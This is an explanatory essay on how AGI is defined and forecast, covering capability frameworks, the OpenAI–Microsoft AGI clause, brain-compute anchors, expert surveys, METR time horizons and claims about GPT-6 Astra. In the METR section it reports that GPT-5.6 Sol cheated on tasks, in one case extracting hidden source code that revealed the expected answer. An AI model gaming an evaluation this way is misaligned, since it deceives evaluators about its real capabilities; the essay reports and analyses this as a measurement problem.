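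Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned about this. They advise reporting the whole profile, and describe a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory storage as having a form of amnesia. The weights also matter less than the criticism suggests. They affect how far away AGI appears to be, but not whether a system counts as AGI, since that requires full marks in every domain. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated storage and retrieval as one ability, as an earlier version of the CHC theory did, and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

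These scores are now badly out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, from November, still relied on the original scores. In Khoja and Hiscott's *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident.

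### DeepMind's ten faculties

In a framework published in March 2026, Burnell and colleagues also divide cognition into ten parts, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

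This list differs from Hendrycks and colleagues' in ways that could change whether a system counts as AGI. Speed makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score, but Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and recommend measuring it separately. Burnell and colleagues also treat metacognition and attention as separate faculties, while Hendrycks and colleagues give neither its own domain. Both teams had to choose how to divide up the mind because psychologists haven't agreed on a single way to do it.

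The evaluation has three stages:

1. Test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be ones it can't have seen during training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and the same tools.
3. Work out what percentage of the people the system beats in each faculty, and draw up a profile.

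Burnell and colleagues want to sample people widely, because a narrow group wouldn't show the full range of human ability. But they also want to know how AI will do in real situations, which call for knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only as adults, typically with the help of formal education. As a compromise, they choose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. This is a more realistic standard than an imaginary adult who has mastered everything. However, the framework doesn't name a population, and a representative sample of Norwegians would differ from one of Nigerians.

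According to the framework, a system that falls below the sample's median in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system that beats the median in all ten faculties should do well in many situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in each faculty, but a sample's maximum is too uncertain because it depends on who happens to take part.

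Few people are above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, the proportion would be only one in 11. So even the middle profile describes a person without the weak spots that most people have.

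When it came out, the framework included no scores for real AI systems. Burnell and colleagues found that tests were most lacking for half of the abilities it lists: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests.

### One system, four verdicts

Suppose that a company releases an AI system with the following invented profile:

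- It works without supervision and does better than people at work that earns 60% of all wages.
- On 100 varied cognitive tasks, including learning new skills within a session, it beats the median skilled adult at 85 and reaches the 90th percentile at 40.
- It gets full marks in four of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains (knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning). It gets nine points for working memory, nine for hearing, eight for retrieval, seven for vision and seven for speed. It gets none for long-term memory storage, because it forgets everything when a session ends and relies on written notes.
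- It has never produced a scientific theory or a style of art that experts compare with Einstein's or Picasso's.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | AGI | It outperforms people at most work, measured by wages |
| Levels of AGI | Competent AGI, but not Expert | It beats the median at most tasks, but reaches the 90th percentile at fewer than half |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI | It scores 80% |
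| Hassabis | Not AGI | It hasn't matched the greatest human achievements |

People who accepted all these facts could still disagree about whether the system was AGI, and no further experiment would settle the disagreement. Giving the system a perfect long-term memory would raise its score to 90% but might not change any of the four verdicts.

Whether a system counts as AGI under OpenAI's charter could change even if the system stayed the same. Suppose all work originally costs $100 billion a year, and the system takes over $60 billion of it. Competition then cuts the price of that part by 90%, to $6 billion, while the rest still costs $40 billion. Measured by price, the system now outperforms people at only 6/46, or 13%, of economically valuable work, so it no longer counts as AGI. To avoid this, the charter would have to use prices from a date before AI affected them.

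### Jagged profiles

The invented system has a jagged profile, with abilities far above the human level in some areas and below it in others. GPT-5's profile was also jagged, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such gaps by using one ability to make up for another, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a huge record of past work at the start of each session. They argue that this is expensive and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. The warning about cost is fair, but a definition based on performance has no reason to penalise a workaround that works, just as it wouldn't penalise a person with a bad memory for keeping a diary.

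AI models' abilities were still uneven in late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and closely related versions of the same question. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers from all 18 models involved vision, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with text.

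Kelly and colleagues used an original question only if at least one model had answered it wrongly in a trial run. The test therefore makes models look somewhat worse than they are, and it can't be used to estimate how often they fail at easy tasks in general. The results do show that the models behind recent mathematical breakthroughs can still make simple mistakes, such as miscounting mugs.

Shulman and Bostrom remarked in 2012 that AI was unlikely to reach the human level in every ability at once, and the record since then supports them. If a definition requires the human level in everything, the first AGI will match people in its weakest ability and be far beyond them in most others, so "human-level AI" is a misleading name for it. If a definition requires the human level only in most things, the first AGI may still fail at something a child can do.

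### Is there a human level?

Majumdar argues in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) that "human-level intelligence" can't define anything, because people's abilities vary with their culture, education and access to tools. Majumdar also points out that nobody has agreed on which tasks to test, how to combine the results, or how much time and computation the humans and machines may use. He calls the phrase a sociological comparison and, like LeCun, denies that human intelligence is general.

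One reply is to specify the people, tasks and conditions, as Burnell and colleagues try to do. Majumdar's own theory allows this. He holds that a claim about AGI has meaning only if it names a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of success and a limit on resources. Many everyday standards are similar. Whether someone is "fit to drive" also depends on the roads, the examiner and the pass mark, but it is still useful to know.

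Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. This is a problem for a system that only just passes. But if AGI means succeeding at, say, 90% of tasks, shifting 1% of the weight from some tasks to others can change a system's success rate by at most one percentage point, so a system that succeeds at 95% would still qualify.

### Do human tests work on machines?

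Psychologists can test people quickly because human abilities are correlated in familiar ways. An adult who knows many rare words has usually read a lot and understands complicated texts, so a short vocabulary test is informative. A language model might know every word in the dictionary and still misread a simple story. Most people can repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once, and how many a person can repeat gives some indication of how well they reason. A calculator can store more digits without being able to reason.

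Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately, so they don't have to assume that a model good at one is good at the next. They also recommend rewording questions to catch models that have memorised the answers. Burnell and colleagues want several kinds of task for each faculty, and a statement of how uncertain each score is. These precautions are sensible, but they can't establish that "working memory" is a single ability in a machine, as it seems to be in people. To find out whether it is, researchers would have to test many different AI systems and see which scores rise and fall together.

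Access to tools makes comparison harder still. If a model can search the internet, a history quiz tests how well it searches, not what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers increasingly don't disclose how the parts fit together. They acknowledge the awkward implication that giving someone a calculator would make that person more intelligent. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools.

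*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition also doesn't specify whether a system may wait for instructions at every step, whereas OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". A model could therefore score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition by answering questions perfectly, yet never finish a project by itself.

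Chollet's approach avoids some of these problems because a new game tests learning directly, but such a test can quickly become obsolete. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 1% for both models in May 2026, four months before GPT-6 Astra's success. ARC Prize cautions, as the AGI Society notes, that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI. The definition therefore still stands, but ARC Prize will need harder tests to apply it.

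### Abilities that people lack

Under a human standard, an AI system gets no credit for abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems already have some of these, such as sensing distance with lasers and producing finished images directly. Models also take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. The framework requires an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person reading it would, but the human sample has no equivalent of taking in text directly.

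Leaving out abilities that people lack matters little if the purpose is to find out whether AI has caught up with people, since a minimum standard doesn't have to cover everything above it. It matters more for predicting how AI might affect the world. Hinton emphasises, for example, that thousands of copies of a model can share what they learn, and no test designed for one person would reveal that.

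Hendrycks and colleagues separate AGI from other thresholds: AI that could engineer a pandemic, AI that could attack critical infrastructure, AI that could do all AI research without people, and AI that could do almost all work better and more cheaply than people. Some of these could arrive before AGI and others after. A government worried about pandemics should therefore test for that danger directly, since a system with an AGI score of 60% could be as dangerous as one with 100%.

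### The AGI clause

For several years, a definition of AGI affected how much money OpenAI and Microsoft could make. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute it.

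The charter was too vague to settle such a dispute. According to a 2024 report in The Information, quoted by Willison, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. That definition doesn't mention human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues reject it because a narrow technology can also be very profitable, such as the iPhone, which has earned billions.

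In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft (2025) said that it would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI, but that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to it would stop once the panel confirmed AGI. When those payments ended would have depended on how a few experts interpreted a contested term. Fletcher and Khan think that arrangements like this may reward delay and vagueness.

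The clause no longer exists. Under the terms OpenAI announced on 27 April 2026 in *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded from these terms that the clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was gone. In July, Malik (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that the companies were revising their deal "again", but the loss of exclusivity he described was already in the April terms.

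Other definitions also suit the people who use them. OpenAI sells tools for work, and its charter defines AGI in terms of work. Hassabis's very high standard lets him praise DeepMind's progress while holding that important scientific problems remain. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which warns about the risks of advanced AI, and his definition gives a single percentage, which policymakers can easily follow. Chollet's definition gives ARC Prize a reason to keep making tests that current models fail. This helps explain why better evidence hasn't led people to agree on a definition, though it doesn't show that any of the definitions is wrong.

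### Should AGI be the goal?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things, and that it encourages bad science because nobody can test a claim about something so poorly defined. They also argue that aiming for "general" systems lets developers put off hard questions about what a system is for and whom it should serve. They want researchers to set more specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve more kinds of people in choosing them.

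The four verdicts on the invented system support their complaint about false agreement. Two people can both say they are working towards AGI when one wants to automate office work and the other wants a new theory of physics. Naming the particular goal instead would make such conversations clearer, and anyone who wants better cancer drugs can measure progress towards them without deciding what general intelligence is.

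The case against having AGI as a goal is weaker. Some researchers want a single system that can learn almost anything, and no list of specific goals captures that. General systems are also useful for specific purposes, since the same language models now write software, prove theorems and search DNA databases. Giving up the goal wouldn't remove the need to measure generality, because companies are building broader systems anyway and governments need to know what those systems can do. A profile like the one Burnell and colleagues propose would be useful for this even if nobody agreed on where to draw the line for AGI.

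## How do forecasters use the brain and the human worker?

Early forecasters of AGI estimated how much the brain computes and asked when a computer could do as much. Most forecasters now use human workers as their standard instead, and ask when AI will do their jobs or finish tasks that take a person a certain amount of time.

### How much does a brain compute?

Moravec made the best-known early estimate. He had worked on computer vision since the early 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his mainframe at that time was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. He started his estimate with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because its job resembled what his programs did.

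*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The best supercomputers of 1998 could do a few per cent of that.

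*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. Moravec was right about the hardware, since a good graphics card for a home computer now does about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) used similar estimates to argue that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century.

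The weakest step in Moravec's calculation is the last, where he scaled the retina's figure up to the whole brain by size. The retina has roughly 100 million neurons and the brain 86 billion, so scaling by neuron count would multiply the figure by less than 1,000 and give about 10¹². Nobody knows which method is right, or whether the rest of the brain works enough like a retina for either method to work.

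The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a much more thorough attempt for the funder Open Philanthropy, and consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used four methods:

- The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's parts. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If imitating each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
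- The functional method, which Moravec used, takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales it up.
- The limit method starts from the brain's 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so a brain at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.
- The communication method uses the amount of information that travels between neurons as a clue to how much the brain computes.

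Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software. He thought it less than 10% likely that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These are estimates of what would be enough, so a more efficient program might need far less. The estimates vary widely even within the mechanistic method, where the highest is 10,000 times the lowest, and Carlsmith acknowledged that neuroscientists had not agreed on an answer.

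An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If Carlsmith is right, thousands of companies own hardware as powerful as a brain but lack the program, which is the difficulty Turing identified in 1951.

### From a brain to a date

Developers create such a program by training it, so a forecaster also needs to know how much computation the training will take. The simplest biological anchor is a human lifetime. A person of about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds, and a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. On this view, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP might produce a system with the abilities of an adult.

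Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, combined this anchor with five others in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. Transformative AI here means AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She weighted each anchor by how likely she thought it was to be right.

| Anchor | What training would take | Weight |
|---|---|---|
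| Lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network about as powerful as a brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after minutes to days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 10% |
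| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since they first evolved, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough. The three neural network anchors use the brain only to set the size of the network. They differ in how long the system has to act before it finds out how well it did. If each lesson takes a day instead of a second, the same number of lessons takes 86,400 times as much computation. The evolution anchor agrees with the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range, once their slip is corrected.

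To get dates, Cotra estimated the largest training run anyone would pay for in each future year. She assumed that a dollar would buy twice as much computation every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She expected spending on a single run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit set by the size of the economy.

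Together, these trends make a given task ten times more affordable about every two and a half years. The evolution anchor is 10^17 times as large as the lifetime anchor, so choosing one over the other moves the date by more than 40 years. Cotra weighted and combined all the anchors and got a median of about 2050.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in December 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He pointed out that nobody would predict AGI's arrival from when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power the brain uses. Brains and AI systems use resources so differently, he argued, that the amount one needs doesn't determine the amount the other needs. In his view, the arrival date depends on when somebody finds a method that works, and a new method can reduce the computation required by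 an unknown factor.

Yudkowsky added that such forecasts have a poor record. In 1988 Moravec had expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010, and they did so in time, but this did not produce human-level AI. Yudkowsky also noted that Cotra's median was thirty years away, a common result in AI forecasts, and suspected that her inputs had been adjusted until the answer sounded reasonable.

Cotra's method already allowed for some of this. It lets the required computation fall as algorithms improve, and it doesn't assume that a machine must compute as much as a brain or evolution did. But Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with sudden discovery, which a steady fall models poorly. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the anchors to set rough bounds on the date, not to pick a year. He thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive this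 century if the computation required by even the expensive anchors became affordable in that time.

Karnofsky's use of the anchors is easier to defend than a median of 2050. It still depends on the anchors with the highest compute estimates being enough, and the evolution anchor is enough only if evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. We can't infer that from our own existence.

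In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040 without changing her mind about the brain. She moved it partly because she had begun to picture a more specific and somewhat lower threshold, at which AI automates much of AI research and so speeds up everything after it.

### After the lifetime figure

Developers soon passed the lifetime figure. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, Google used 2.5 × 10²⁴ for PaLM in 2022, and xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025. Grok 4's training took about 500 times as much compute as the central estimate for a human lifetime, and about five times as much as the lifetime estimate from the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range (10¹⁷ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁶ FLOP).

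PaLM wasn't AGI, so a lifetime's worth of computation isn't enough to produce AGI with the methods of 2022. Cotra had given only a 5% chance that it would be enough. She was right to be doubtful, partly because the models have poor sample efficiency and partly because the lifetime figure leaves out the head start people get from evolution.

On the other hand, AI did become far more useful as training runs passed through this region, roughly as someone who trusted the low anchors would have expected. This supports those anchors only weakly, because so much else improved at the same time. But it does count against the view that AI would stay feeble until training runs used close to evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP.

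Some of Cotra's least accurate inputs had nothing to do with biology, so even a perfect measurement of the brain would not have corrected them. For example, researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months, at least three times as fast as she assumed.

### Every task and every occupation

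Other forecasters ask when machines will do what people do, without estimating the brain's computation. The largest survey of this kind is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals.

Some survey respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions require only that this be feasible, not that anyone adopt the machines.

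| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by (2023 survey) | 50% chance by (2022 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

In the 2023 survey, the date for a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation is 69 years later than the date for every task. But occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

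The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. That probably made them think of the hardest cases, whereas "every task" is abstract and easy to pass over. Researchers in the survey also gave later dates when asked how likely an event was by a given year than when asked for the year by which it would reach a given probability.

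A difference in the question's wording changed the answer by more than most evidence could. So the survey is good evidence that AI researchers disagree and that their forecasts moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023, but very weak evidence for any particular date. The answers are also three years old, from a time when no model could reliably finish a programming task that takes a skilled person an hour.

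### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make them, avoids vague wording by specifying tests. Its main question about AGI asks when someone will announce a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, using text, images and sound, in which the judges are trying to expose it
- assemble a complicated model car, with a robot's hands, from the instructions written for people
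- get at least 75% on every subject in a large set of exam questions and 90% on average
- write correct programs for 90% of a set of interview-level problems at the first attempt

An easier question, about "weakly general" AI, combines a Turing test, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, the math section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

During 2025, the median date for the harder question was in the early 2030s, decades earlier than the median when the question opened in 2020. Precise criteria make it possible to settle which forecasts were right, but they can also make the question a poor measure of what people care about. A system that could run a company might fail because nobody had connected it to a robot that could build the car, and a system built to pass the four tests might not be useful for much else.

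Forecasters who choose tests to track progress towards human-level AI also need to argue that the tests measure that progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster improvement on benchmarks. But it notes that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor proxy for human-level AI can expect rapid improvement on them and still think human-level AI is far away.

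### Measuring AI in human hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, that it should complete half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model usually finishes much faster.

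METR runs each AI agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds at half of 8-hour tasks, a third of 16-hour tasks and 80% of 2-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours.

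The people who set the times are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they are unfamiliar with each task when they start, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who take longer than someone who already knows the project. For most tasks, the official time is the average time of the people who succeeded.

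From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and then it began doubling faster. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours within weeks of that prediction. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the model.

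According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. When METR (2026) introduced the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

Cheating is a further problem. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

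In November 2026, METR added longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours by about the middle of 2028.

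### How far can the trend be trusted?

The trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than they should have been, by about as much as individuals differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

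Steady doubling in the length of tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks were for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Human time is a convenient unit, but the things that make a job slow for a person, such as typing or looking things up, may add almost no difficulty for a machine.

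The kind of task matters even more. METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In November it also asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough. Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. Using data from OpenAI and Google on their internal research tasks, Naam put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks and nine for Google's. Estimates extrapolated from the chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

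This is a strong reason not to read a one-week horizon as the ability to replace an employee for a week, but the ratios themselves are less reliable. Naam got the longer estimates by converting scores on a general index of AI ability into horizons, not from METR's measurements of those models, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The human standard may also differ between METR's tests and the companies' tasks. If an employee who knows the code needs 16 minutes for a task, a freelancer might need several hours, and METR's times are closer to the freelancer's. Part of the apparent gap between tests and real work could therefore come from the difference between these two kinds of worker.

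### Forecasting from the speed of research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The group's later model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), follows Cotra's method in estimating how much "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better algorithms) a milestone requires and when developers will have that much. But it doesn't base the requirement on the brain.

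The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasting model originally used METR's time horizons to set the requirement for this milestone. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

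By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. For example, if engineers worked 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubled every six months, they would work three times as fast after a year.

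METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

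Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. (METR's main measurement was 1.9, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) Even under the group's most aggressive model in August, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%. The forecasters now all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

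| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods counts for less because they share much of their evidence. Most draw on recent data about Anthropic, and the full model gives the earliest date only after nearly all its predictions are discarded for not matching the 1.7. That number is uncertain, because METR's estimate of the overall speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. The estimate is only 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its effect would be about 1.3, well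 below 1.7.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check it. The main measurement comes from benchmarks, which favour the well-defined tasks that AI does best.

Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early results from a test at Epoch AI. The answer could still be yes a year later, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. The AI 2027 forecasters also have a mixed record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted, and later revised that estimate to about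 75%.

Still, this is better evidence about the next few years than an estimate of what a brain computes, because it comes from the systems people are building and bears directly on whether those systems will help build better ones. The forecast no longer needs a number from neuroscience. It uses people as a standard for AI to surpass, and the model even rates AI's research judgement by where it would rank among human researchers.

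It may be hard to tell when a company has reached this milestone, because no company has to choose between its AI systems and the world's best human researchers. A company that had reached it would probably keep both.

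## Has AI reached the human level?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within days two executives suggested that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now". He expected the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next one to cross most people's threshold for AGI, but he didn't know which. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he also predicted that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model".

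Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, was more definite. On 6 September he posted "AGI has arrived" on X. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved AGI. Fridman had asked how soon AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion, and Fortune (2026) reported that Huang hedged his answer by pointing out that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable.

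Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, answered the September post within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did, since OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips, but that doesn't make Huang's claim false.

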